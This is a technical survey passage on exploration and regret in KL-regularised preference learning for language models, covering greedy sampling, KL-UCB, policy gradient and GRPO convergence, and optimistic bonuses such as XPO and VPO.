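For the Bradley–Terry model, the safe figure is exp(2η). It matches the proof step that compares two Gibbs policies, each within a factor of exp(η) of the reference. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites the online result with exp(2η). *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives exp(η) for the offline result, although the theorem itself has exp(2η + 1).

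The discrepancy is large, since at η = 10, exp(η) is about 22,000 and exp(2η) is about 490 million. But the last row of the table shows a better proof reducing the exponent from 9η to η for the same algorithm. None of these exponents therefore measures how greedy sampling behaves, and a lower bound is needed to determine that.

### A lower bound for online DPO

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail for a long time when it draws both responses from the current policy. Their problem has one prompt and two actions. For any η above about 5.5, they show that some reference policy can lead to this failure. With at least some constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(η/8) rounds is at least 1/8 short of the optimum. They add that the same holds for offline DPO and for the iterative version that collects labels in large batches.

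Suppose η = 100, a common response has reward 0.5, and a rare one has reward 1 and reference probability exp(−12.5), about one in 270,000. The optimal policy gives the rare response almost every time. After a regularisation penalty of 12.5/100, it scores 0.875, compared with 0.5 for the reference. A learner that starts from the reference and draws two responses a round has a 37% chance of never having seen the rare one after 134,000 rounds. Until it does, it only compares the common response with itself, which provides no basis for changing its policy.

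Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as the greedy algorithm does, would not help here, because the reference policy produces the rare response no more often. But a learner that deliberately tries both responses a few times can easily solve the problem.

If the reference assigns probability p to the best response, sampling from the reference finds it in about 1/p draws. If p is far below exp(−ηR), the penalty is too strong for the optimal policy to use that response much, so missing it does little harm. Missing it is damaging when it is rare in the reference but common in the optimal policy. The number of draws needed to find a response that matters is therefore capped roughly by the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(ηR).

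This result is compatible with logarithmic regret, because the logarithm describes what happens at a fixed η as the number of rounds grows without limit, and the constant absorbs the early failures. At η = 100, the factor η exp(2η) is about 10^89, so the upper bound allows the learner to fail for longer than anyone could run it. The lower bound shows that exp(η/8) is necessary in some cases and the upper bound shows that exp(2η) is sufficient, which leaves a wide gap. At η = 10 the lower bound covers fewer than two rounds, so it has no practical importance there, and the exponential is a proven obstacle only when regularisation is very weak.

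### How a bonus makes the cost linear

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents KL-UCB, an algorithm for direct rewards whose regret bound has a factor of η in place of the exponential. Its regret is of order η × d × log(NT), where N is the number of candidate reward functions. In each round, KL-UCB fits the rewards, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, and samples from the resulting Gibbs policy. It differs from greedy sampling only in the reward estimate, so the policy is still random and tied to the reference. The bound holds without assuming anything about how well the reference covers good responses, and the paper extends it to problems with H successive decisions, with an extra factor of H².

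The greedy proof bounds the regret of a round by η times the mean of e², the squared error, under the Gibbs policy of r + γe for some γ between 0 and 1. Relating that policy to the learner's own, at γ = 1, costs the factor exp(2η). Now suppose the bonus is large enough that the estimate is never below the truth, so e is never negative. Differentiating the mean squared error with respect to γ gives

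η × Cov(e², e)

with the covariance taken under the Gibbs policy at that γ. When e is non-negative, e² rises with e, so the covariance cannot be negative. The mean squared error is then largest at γ = 1, which is the learner's own policy. The regret is at most η times the error on responses the learner is actually drawing, and the exponential disappears.

This argument fails when the learner underestimates a reward. In the three-response example, the greedy learner's squared error on the third response is 1. At η = 10, its policy gives that response a probability of 0.0002, while the optimal policy gives it 0.83, so the data the learner collects contain almost no evidence of its largest error.

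For K separate actions, the version of KL-UCB in Ji and colleagues' bandit paper gives an action with N(a) tries a bonus of √(2 ln(TK/δ)/N(a)) and caps the total estimate at 1. With T = 10,000, K = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bonus stays above 1 for the first 26 tries, so the third response keeps an estimate of 1 despite its unlucky start. Once the estimates for the other two have settled near their true values, the learner draws the third about 83% of the time. It would do the same for a response whose true reward was 0, until enough tries had brought the bonus down.

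### Which bound is smaller

Wang and colleagues compare the two guarantees for direct rewards. The bound for greedy sampling has a factor of exp(2η) ln T where the bound for KL-UCB has d, so greedy sampling has the better bound when exp(2η) ln T is below d, up to constants.

With a million rounds and a reward class of eluder dimension d = 1,000, the greedy factor at η = 1 is about 100, a tenth of KL-UCB's. At η = 3 it is about 5,600, and KL-UCB has the better bound. The two are equal at η ≈ 2.1. A richer reward class moves this point surprisingly little, because the eluder dimension, as defined here, is a sum over T rounds of terms no larger than 1 and so cannot exceed T. With a million rounds, greedy sampling can therefore have the smaller bound only if η is below about 5.6, however complicated the rewards.

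These comparisons are between upper bounds with unknown constants, so they do not measure performance. In the small simulation by Wang and colleagues, the same arithmetic would put the crossover near η = 1, but greedy sampling was still ahead at moderate η. Its advantage therefore seems to last longer than the bounds suggest.

The KL-UCB bound also stops growing with η, because Wang and colleagues prove a second bound for the algorithm, of order √(dT), that does not depend on η. With d = 1,000 and a million rounds, the second bound is the smaller one once η exceeds about 32.

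### Two regimes

How much regret is unavoidable, whatever the algorithm? For K separate actions with direct rewards, Ji and colleagues answer this almost completely. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case regret is

- ηK when η is below √(T/K)
- √(KT) when η is above √(T/K)

The two expressions agree at the boundary, which for 100 actions and a million rounds is η = 100, where both equal 10,000. KL-UCB achieves these rates, and no algorithm can do better on every problem, apart from logarithmic factors. A linear dependence on η is therefore unavoidable while the penalty is fairly strong, but an exponential dependence is specific to particular algorithms. The √(KT) rate is standard for bandits without a penalty.

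The lower bounds also explain why the regimes differ. After t rounds spread over K actions, a learner cannot reliably detect reward differences of about Δ = √(K/t). If ηΔ is small, the optimal policy stays close to the reference, and misjudging a constant fraction of the actions loses only about ηΔ², or ηK/t, per round. Summed over T rounds, this gives about ηK log T. If ηΔ is large compared with ln K, the optimal policy puts most of its weight on the best action, and missing that action loses about Δ per round. With Δ = √(K/T), the total over T rounds is about TΔ, or √(KT). The fast rates depend on the loss being quadratic in Δ, which requires that undetected reward differences change the optimal policy only slightly.

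For a given η and K actions, the learner faces something like an ordinary bandit for the first η²K rounds and benefits from the penalty only after that. With η = 10 and 1,000 actions, this takes 100,000 rounds. Whether a penalty counts as weak thus depends on how many labels a project can collect. Rewards follow patterns across responses to real prompts, so these responses are not separate actions, and the number of possible texts is not a suitable value for K.

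Ji and colleagues checked the pattern with four actions, a uniform reference and a million rounds, where the boundary is at η = 500. They ran KL-UCB with η = 5, 20, 100 and 500 and with no penalty, on many problems with different reward gaps, and recorded the worst regret across them at each point in the run. The worst regret grew as √T without a penalty, but with one its growth slowed over time, and slowed more when η was smaller. The test did not include greedy sampling.

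Fixed datasets show the same split. The offline paper by Ji and colleagues analyses a pessimistic learner with n recorded rewards, S prompts, A actions and a coverage coefficient C for the optimal policy. Its shortfall is about ηSAC/n when η is below √(n/(SAC)) and about √(SAC/n) above it, and matching lower bounds show that both rates are close to optimal. The first rate is not simply linear in η, because C also depends on η. In the three-response example, C grows with η but cannot exceed 100, because the rarest response has a reference probability of 1%. An offline learner's shortfall therefore depends on the coverage coefficient of its particular problem, which may be far below exp(η).

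### Regularised and ordinary regret

All of these results measure regret on the regularised objective. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret, which counts only reward. In the three-response example with η = 1, the policy that is optimal for the regularised objective has zero regularised regret by definition, but its average reward is 0.22. Always giving the third response would earn 1, so the policy's ordinary regret grows by 0.78 every round. At η = 10, the optimal policy's ordinary regret still grows by 0.08 every round.

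The difference has a simple bound. Let p be the reference probability of the best response. A policy that always gives this response scores its reward minus ln(1/p)/η, and the regularised optimum scores at least as much. It follows that, in each round,

ordinary regret ≤ regularised regret + ln(1/p)/η

To make ordinary regret small, the learner must weaken the penalty as it collects more data. With KL-UCB, setting η = √(T/K) keeps the regularised regret near √(KT). The second term adds ln(1/p) × √(KT) over T rounds, so the total grows at the usual bandit rate. In the three-response example with a million rounds, this setting makes the second term 0.008 per round.

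The guarantee for greedy sampling is useful only if the penalty weakens slowly. Its factor exp(2η) must stay below T, so η can grow no faster than ½ ln T. After a million rounds that is 6.9, and the second term is 0.67. Greedy sampling may do much better than this in practice, but the theorems guarantee almost nothing about whether it finds the highest-reward response. Xie and colleagues concentrate on weak penalties for the same reason, since a method whose bound is not exponential in η can let the penalty fade and still have a guarantee for plain reward.

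The appropriate measure depends on how the reward is produced. If it comes from a model trained to imitate human judgement, a developer may want to keep the penalty and has little use for low ordinary regret. If a program checks whether an answer is right, reward without the penalty is closer to the goal.

### Scoring only the top-ranked response

Greedy methods look much better under a different measure, temperature-zero regret. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, defines it as the difference in true reward between the best response and the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The learner still samples from the random Gibbs policy to collect its comparisons, but those samples do not count towards the regret.

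Temperature-zero regret is an easier target than regularised regret. Suppose the learner in the three-response example estimates the third response's reward as 0.8 instead of 1 and gets the other two right. The ranking is still correct, so temperature-zero regret is zero. But at η = 10, regularised regret is about 0.05 per round, because the policy gives the third response a probability of 41% instead of 83%.

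Kang proves that the expected cumulative temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long online training continues. The result covers online DPO with both responses sampled from the current policy, provided the optimisation is exact. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons between samples from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with n.

The proof assumes that, for almost every prompt, one response has a higher reward than all others the reference model can produce, by at least some fixed margin. A reward function that ranks the wrong response highest then differs enough from the true reward to predict people's choices noticeably worse on average. The chance that such a function still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

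Kang defends the margin as a restriction to differences that people would notice. This is a strong assumption for text, because changing a comma in the best answer usually gives another that is nearly as good. When rewards come from checking answers, many responses may share the top reward exactly, which violates the condition as stated. A natural variant would treat tied responses as one.

A deeper problem is that the margin has to hold for every reward function the learner might fit, including the false ones. If two reward functions differ everywhere by less than half the margin, they must rank the same response first. The weights of a neural reward model vary continuously, so one can move from any setting to any other in small steps, and no step can change the top response while the margin holds. Either all settings agree on the best response, in which case there is nothing to learn, or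 the margin fails for some of them. The theorem can therefore apply to a finite list of reward functions, or to a class with the near-ties removed, but not to an ordinary neural reward model with its full range of weights.

The constant may also be huge. Kang uses compactness to show that wrong reward functions predict choices worse by at least some positive amount, but doesn't calculate that amount. Weak regularisation can shrink the evidence further, because with rewards between 0 and 1, a pair may be up to exp(2η) times less likely under the current policy than under the reference, or about 490 million times at η = 10. A bound with such a constant can exceed any total a real project would accumulate.

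By the offline theorem, a learner that always sampled from the reference model and refitted after each comparison would also have bounded temperature-zero regret, so the result does not favour greedy sampling over simpler ways of collecting data. This measure does not penalise exploration, because it excludes the responses people read while labelling.

Temperature-zero regret relies on finding the response that the reward model ranks highest among all those the reference model could produce. For long text, developers can only approximate this search with best-of-n sampling, which will miss the top-ranked response if the reference model almost never produces it.

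## Policy gradients that learn only from their own samples

Developers rarely train language models by greedy sampling, which jumps to the Gibbs policy of each new reward estimate. They more often use PPO and related policy gradient methods, which adjust the model's weights in small steps along the gradient of the expected reward and add no bonus for uncertainty. In a bandit, the basic policy gradient method converges to the best action without deliberate exploration, but it can take extremely long if the starting policy rarely chooses that action.

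### Why rare responses get little push

The theory gives each response y its own adjustable score θ(y) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)), summed over all responses z

Raising θ(y) slightly increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and reduces the probability of every other response z at the rate π(y)π(z). Let V be the expected reward, Σ π(z) r(z). Multiplying each change in probability by the corresponding reward and adding up gives

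slope of V in θ(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Each step adds α times this slope to every score, where α is the learning rate. Most papers on the subject call it η, but it is unrelated to the strength of regularisation.

Suppose a prompt has one correct response with reward 1 and one wrong response with reward 0. If the correct response has probability 0.1, the policy gradient with respect to its score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. At probability 0.001, the gradient is about 0.001, or 90 times smaller. An equal change in score also moves a small probability less, so the probability grows about 8,000 times more slowly. With a step size of α = 0.4, the correct response takes about 18 steps to reach probability one half from 0.1, and about 1,270 from 0.001.

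A learner that works from samples has to estimate the slope. It draws a response y, receives a reward R, adds α(1 − π(y))R to θ(y) and subtracts απ(z)R from the score θ(z) of every other response z. Drawing the rare correct response therefore raises its score by almost αR, but this happens on average only once in a thousand draws. The average update equals α times the slope.

### Convergence with exact gradients

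*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that can compute the policy gradient exactly. Such a learner has nothing to discover by exploring, so the only open question is how quickly it reaches the best action.

Their proof for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1 combines two facts. The length of the slope vector is at least the best action's probability times the shortfall in expected reward. And with α = 0.4, each step raises the expected reward by at least a fifth of that length squared. Let c be the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. A shortfall of δ then shrinks by at least c²δ²/5 in a step, and it follows that

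shortfall after t steps ≤ 5 / (c² t)

They also prove that the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, so the 1/t rate is tight. Progress slows near the optimum because the slope approaches zero there too.

If the learner starts from a uniform policy over K actions, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. This is useless for text, where K is enormous. A pretrained model helps because it may already give a good response a probability of 0.1. If that probability never drops below 0.1, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 50,000 steps. With c = 0.001, the same guarantee takes 500 million steps. These figures are pessimistic, since in the two-response example the number of steps needed grows roughly as one over the starting probability, not one over its square.

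Learning speed depends on more than the starting probability of the best response, because a merely decent response can slow progress. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000. After the swap, the initial gradient is 0.038 for the second action and 0.009 for the best one, so the policy comes to favour the second action. The expected reward then rises to about 0.9, which shrinks the best action's advantage to about 0.1. The best action's probability falls before it eventually recovers.

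Softmax policy gradient can be far slower on problems with many successive decisions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, a 2023 survey, describes cases in which the method takes exponential time just to reduce the shortfall to a constant level. Here too, the cause is that the best action's probability gets close to zero.

### Entropy and the shape of the objective

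With a KL penalty, the slope has the same form:

slope of J in θ(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − (1/η) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − J(π))

The logarithm pushes a response's probability back up when it falls below the reference value, but the factor π(y) makes that push small for rare responses. In the earlier three-response example, training starts at the reference policy, where the logarithm is zero, and the second response gets a push of 0.10 while the third gets 0.0085. The first steps therefore strongly favour the second response, although the optimal policy at η = 10 gives the third a probability of 83%.

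Entropy regularisation is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, and Mei and colleagues prove that it makes policy gradient converge considerably faster when gradients are exact. At the optimum, each action's score equals η times its reward, plus a constant shared by all actions. Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − (α/η) × p, where p is the smallest probability of any action and the step size α is at most η. Entropy keeps p above some positive number throughout training, so the error shrinks geometrically. The same algebra works for the general KL penalty.

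The geometric rate describes convergence to the regularised optimum, while the 1/t rate was for convergence to the best action, so the two rates apply to different tasks. The guarantee also depends on the probability of the rarest action. In the three-response example at η = 10, the smallest probability at the optimum is about 0.0027, and a learner near the optimum needs at most about 870 steps to reduce its error tenfold. With 10^517 possible hundred-token responses, the rarest has a probability below 10^−517, so the bound on the number of steps is too large to be useful.

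Mei and colleagues suggest training with entropy regularisation first and then switching it off so that the policy can reach the best action. Their bound on the length of the regularised phase grows as exp(η), so it is again large when the regularisation is weak.

Because the gradients are exact, this speed-up cannot come from discovering anything. Ahmed and others (2019) had reported experiments in which entropy helped optimisation, and Mei and colleagues argue that it does so by changing the shape of the objective. Near the optimum, the slope is proportional to the shortfall without entropy, but with entropy it is at least proportional to the square root of the shortfall, which is 100 times larger when the shortfall is 0.0001. The objective then behaves more like a parabola, which gradient methods handle well.

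Entropy also keeps the policy varied, but Mei and colleagues note that this variety does not depend on how uncertain the learner is about each action. If an entropy bonus improves training, that is therefore weak evidence that the learner had been exploring too little.

The natural policy gradient changes the update instead of the objective. For softmax policies it removes the factor π(y), so without a penalty each step adds α × r(y) to the score of y. With a KL penalty, each step moves every log-probability, whether the response is rare or common, a fraction α/η of the way towards its value under the Gibbs policy, apart from a shared constant. When α = η, the policy reaches the Gibbs policy in one step, which is the same update that greedy sampling makes. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cen and others proved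 a geometric convergence rate for the natural gradient with entropy regularisation, and shows that exact natural gradients have a geometric rate even without entropy.

### Why sampled gradients keep trying other actions

A learner that sees only the rewards of its own samples could, in principle, get stuck like the learner that always takes the best-looking action. Early convergence proofs for such learners relied on extra techniques. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compares earlier results and reports that Ding and others (2021) used entropy regularisation and a learning rate that decays as 1/t to obtain a convergence rate of order 1/√t.

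The 2023 paper proves that neither device is necessary. The plain sampled update converges to the best action with probability 1, at a rate of order 1/t, if the learning rate is a small enough constant. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

To see why the learner does not get stuck, suppose there are two initially equally likely actions with fixed rewards of 0.5 and 1, and α is 1. If the learner keeps drawing the worse action, each draw raises that action's score by 0.5 × (1 − π), where π is its current probability. These increases shrink towards zero as π approaches 1, so after t such draws the better action still has a probability of about 1/t. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so by a standard result in probability the learner is certain to draw the better action eventually. The probability of drawing only the worse action is about 0.6% over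 the first 100 rounds and about 0.06% over the first 1,000.

Mei and colleagues call this "weak exploration". It guarantees that the learner will eventually succeed, but success may take a long time. In one of their constructions, the learner makes almost no progress for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. They saw such plateaus in simulations with ten actions where the best one started with a probability of 0.03 or 0.02. Subtracting the average past reward from each new reward, a common way to reduce noise, made those plateaus worse. The learner had mostly drawn a fairly good action, so the average was already high, and the best action's reward was only slightly above it.

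### Faster updates can commit to a wrong action

The natural gradient loses its advantage when it runs on samples. It then adds α × r(y)/π(y) to the score of the sampled action, and dividing by π(y) corrects for how often the learner draws that action. In the same two-action problem, one draw of the worse action raises its probability from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 84%. Each draw adds at least 0.5 to the worse action's score, so if the learner keeps drawing it, the better action's probability shrinks geometrically and the sum of that probability over all rounds is finite. This leaves a probability of about 24% that the learner never draws the better action.

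The 2021 paper by Mei and colleagues generalises this with a quantity called the committal rate. Suppose a learner samples the same action in every round. The committal rate is the largest exponent κ for which the total probability of the other actions falls at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of rounds. A learner is certain to reach the optimum only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal action. The ordinary softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The natural gradient and a variant that rescales each gradient to a fixed length both have infinite rates, and each has a positive probability of converging to any given action.

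The paper derives a trade-off from this. If a method commits to some wrong action as fast as it would to the best one, and drawing the best action never lowers that action's probability, the method cannot both reach the optimum with certainty and converge faster than 1/t. If several copies are run and the best is kept, the chance of failure falls geometrically with the number of copies. The paper suggests the trade-off as a reason why PPO, which many researchers interpret as a relative of the natural gradient, gives such different results with different random seeds.

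The theorems apply only loosely to PPO, because they assume positive rewards without noise and PPO limits the size of each policy change. The results also depend heavily on the baseline, an amount subtracted from every reward. With positive rewards and no baseline, every action the learner draws becomes more likely, including bad ones. If the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, the sampled natural gradient reaches the optimum with certainty and at a geometric rate, but the learner would need to know those rewards to choose such a baseline.

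### Large learning rates

The plain gradient can also come close to committing to one action if its steps are large. In the two-action problem with α = 100, a single early draw of the worse action leaves the better one with a probability of about 2 × 10^−22. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves that the plain sampled gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof is again for bandits without tied rewards, and it does not bound how long convergence takes.

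The paper's simulations use four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The earlier theory would require a learning rate below 0.00007 for this problem. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the optimum at a rate of 100, and three were at 1,000. The other runs at these two high rates finished extremely close to the optimum. Large steps therefore make the final stage of convergence faster but can delay its start for a very long time.

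Regret bounds for a finite number of rounds need much smaller steps. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds n if

α ≤ Δmin² / (120 Δmax ln(nk))

where k is the number of actions, and Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps to the best reward. With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and 1, and a million rounds, α must be below about 0.000005. Leaving out its unknown constant, the regret bound is then about 60 million, more than the learner could possibly lose.

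Lattimore also reports that Baudry and others (2025) found a small flaw in the 2023 proof of logarithmic regret. The corrected argument probably gives a regret bound that is a power of the logarithm instead.

The condition on α cannot be relaxed very far. Lattimore's companion paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm in which one action has reward 1, another has 1 − Δ and the rest have 0. If α is a large enough multiple of Δ², regret can grow linearly over long runs. As with exact gradients, the cause is a second-best action whose reward is close to that of the best. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a threshold for logarithmic regret that scales as one over the number of actions, consistent with a conjecture by Baudry and others.

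The number of possible texts is again the wrong value to use here, because a language model's responses share weights, so an update that makes one correct proof more likely also makes similar proofs more likely. None of these theorems covers shared weights, which can raise or lower the probability of a rare response.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is right. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of G responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the results to take a policy gradient step.

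Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse an idealised GRPO as a continuous-time bandit, without a KL penalty or PPO's limits on step size. With a perfect checker, the probability g of a correct answer to a given prompt grows at the rate α × (g(1 − g))^1.5, and the probability of a wrong answer at time t eventually falls as 4/(α²t²).

Without the division by the standard deviation, the exponent would be 2, so the division helps rare correct answers. The time needed to raise g from 0.001 to one half is about 63/α with the division and about 1,010/α without it. Starting from 0.1, the times are about 5/α and 13/α.

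This advantage depends on groups large enough to contain correct answers. If each sample is correct with probability g = 0.001 and a group has G = 16 samples, about 98% of groups contain no correct answer. Their rewards are all equal, so they produce no update. When a group contains exactly one correct answer, that answer's standardised reward is √(G − 1). When correct answers are much rarer than one in G, dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies the average update towards them by only about √(G − 1), or 3.9 for a group of 16. The waiting time is again proportional to 1/g.

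When rewards are 0 or 1, a learner that keeps drawing wrong answers to a prompt gets no signal from that prompt, and its policy changes only through what it learns on other prompts. Passive exploration then fails because the learner has too few samples, and a smaller learning rate does not help. With positive rewards, the natural gradient instead commits further to the wrong answers it keeps drawing.

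Imperfect checkers change the speed of learning and sometimes its direction. Rad and colleagues define J as the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, learning goes in the right direction if J is positive and in reverse if J is negative. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, which slows learning but still leads to full accuracy. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, with GRPO on Python tasks and added artificial errors to the checker. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

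The analysis also divides correct answers into modes, such as different ways to solve a problem. Training reinforces each mode in proportion to its probability, so the mode that starts out most likely gains on the others and eventually takes all the probability, even though the rest are equally correct. A KL penalty changes this outcome because the Gibbs policy keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the reference model.

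## Bonuses that reward the model for uncertain responses

A learner that trains only on its own samples may take a very long time to sample a rare response. An uncertainty bonus can shorten that time, as KL-UCB shows, but KL-UCB needs an uncertainty estimate for every possible response, which nobody can compute for free-form text. Since 2024, several groups have instead built the bonus into the training loss. They mainly want to use fewer labels and, in the extreme case, to find good responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces.

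### The term that XPO adds

DPO fits the policy to the recorded comparisons by minimising

L(π) = −Σ ln σ( (1/η) [ln(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))] )

where y₊ is the response that people preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, minimises

L(π) + α Σ ln π(ỹ)

In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. The added sum is over every ỹ drawn so far, and α is a positive weight. Minimising the sum lowers the probability of typical reference responses, which leaves more probability for other responses.

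This looks like a crude push away from the reference, but it follows from optimism. Let r be any reward function, π its Gibbs policy and V(r) = (1/η) ln Z the best objective value anyone could achieve if r were true. The Gibbs formula gives, for every response y,

V(r) = r(y) − (1/η) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Averaging both sides over responses from the reference policy gives

V(r) − E_ref[r] = −(1/η) E_ref[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

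The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so its objective value is E_ref[r]. The left side is therefore the predicted improvement over the reference policy under r. Up to a constant, XPO's added term is an estimate of this improvement multiplied by a negative number. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore picks one with a large predicted improvement.

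In the three-response example at η = 10, the predicted improvement is 0.40 under the true rewards and 0.23 under the mistaken estimate, which gives the third response a reward of 0. While the data contain few comparisons with the third response, both reward functions fit them about equally well, so the bonus leads the learner to select the true one and start drawing the third response. If that response were bad, the new comparisons would soon count against it. The theory sets α in proportion to 1/√T, so the bonus has a total weight of order √T, while the evidence grows with every informative comparison.

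In the problem where online DPO fails, the learner only compares the common response with itself, so the DPO loss is the same for every policy. XPO's bonus term then lowers the common response's probability as far as the set of policies allows, and the learner samples the rare response in the next round.

Drawing one of the two responses from the reference policy also matters. If both came from the current policy, the algorithm would again compare a response with itself once the policy had switched to the rare response. Xie and colleagues remark that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring even if the reference policy covers good responses well.

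### What the guarantee requires

With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy that XPO produces in T rounds falls short of the regularised optimum by at most a constant times

(B + R) exp(2R) × √( C ln(MT/δ) (ln T)² / T )

Here R is the reward range and M is the number of policies in the class the learner searches. B limits how far those policies can depart from the reference, with |ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))| at most ηB for every policy π in the class. C is the coverability coefficient, which is what the coverage coefficient would be if the best possible sampling distribution replaced the reference.

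For K responses, C is at most K, because a uniform distribution gives each response probability 1/K. In the problem where online DPO fails, C is at most 2, even though the reference policy's coverage coefficient is about 270,000. For a fixed reward range, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as C ln M/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. A more general version of the theorem gives bounds that are polynomial in the number of features when rewards are linear. Neither version requires the reference policy to cover good responses, and neither bound is exponential in η.

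The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the regularised optimum. It also assumes that the learner minimises the XPO loss exactly in every round. That loss is not convex when regularisation is weak, so the learner may need a lot of computation even if it needs few labels. For text, C could be as large as the number of possible responses. The guarantee is useful only if the policies in the class resemble one another enough to keep C small.

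The 1/ε² rate is also slower than the 1/ε rate of greedy sampling at a fixed η. Xie and colleagues believe a tighter analysis is possible for strong penalties. Their current theorem matters most when the penalty is weak and the reference is poor.

### SELM and VPO

V(r) alone cannot be used as a bonus for preference data, because adding 5 to every reward raises V(r) by 5 but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the Gibbs policy. XPO avoids this problem by subtracting the reference policy's average reward from V(r).

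*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) makes the choice explicit by fixing a calibration policy π_cal and considering only reward functions whose average under that policy is zero. The same algebra then gives V(r) = −(1/η) E_cal[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))], so VPO adds a multiple of E_cal[ln π(y)] to the DPO loss. This is XPO's term if the calibration policy is the reference policy, but unlike XPO, VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Reversing the term's sign gives a pessimistic version for offline data.

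SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024), also subtracts the reference policy's average reward and gets the same kind of term. The three methods therefore differ less in their bonuses than in their sampling and proofs. Xie and colleagues point out that SELM has no proven bound on the number of samples it needs, and that VPO's bound covers only linear rewards and is exponential in η.

### The objection that the bonus cancels out

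Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the existing theory of these bonuses fails under a KL penalty. According to their lemma, fitting a reward by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss leads to the same set of policies as fitting it by minimising that loss minus κV(r), for some positive κ.

By definition, V(r) = (1/η) ln E_ref[exp(η r(y))]. DPO replaces r(y) with (1/η) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which turns the exponential into π(y)/π_ref(y). The average of this ratio under the reference policy is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus vanishes and only the DPO loss remains.

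The replacement is the weak point because it drops a constant that matters here. The reward equals (1/η) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, and that constant is V(r), which is the whole bonus. DPO can drop it because comparisons do not depend on it, but dropping it here amounts to shifting every reward function until V(r) is zero. If nothing fixes the constant, the second fit has no solution, because adding ever larger constants to the rewards keeps lowering its loss.

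V(r) is therefore not useful by itself, as the lemma shows, but XPO does not use it alone. In the three-response example, the true and mistaken rewards both get a bonus of 0 under the lemma's convention, but they get 0.40 and 0.23 under XPO's. The lemma and the XPO theorem have different conditions, so the lemma does not invalidate the theorem. The lemma also does not apply to VPO, because VPO constrains the average reward.

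In an appendix, Li and colleagues concede most of this, saying that the losses SELM, VPO and XPO actually use differ from the one the lemma covers and work in practice. Two narrower complaints remain. VPO's implementation uses rejected responses in place of the calibration policy, although their average reward need not be zero. The derivations also do not extend to penalties other than KL. For some of those, such as one based on the Hellinger distance, Li and colleagues show that the bonus V(r) pulls the policy towards the reference. The abstract attributes this pull to the KL penalty as well, but the paper's table lists the KL bonus as a constant, which would not move the policy.

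Their alternative, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), requires the bonus to favour a response more strongly the less often past policies have sampled it. In practice, they use the reference policy in place of the past policies. Under a KL penalty, GEB rewards a high value of E_ref[u(y)], where u is any positive function that falls as π(y) rises. They test versions based on −π(y), 1/π(y) and arctanh(1 − π(y)). XPO's −ln π(y) also has this form, so XPO is a special case of GEB.

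GEB's condition concerns rarity, not uncertainty. Its bonus treats a response that is rare under the reference the same after a thousand comparisons as after none. XPO's bonus does too, but the XPO theorem shows that the data eventually outweigh the bonus. Satisfying GEB's condition does not by itself guarantee this.

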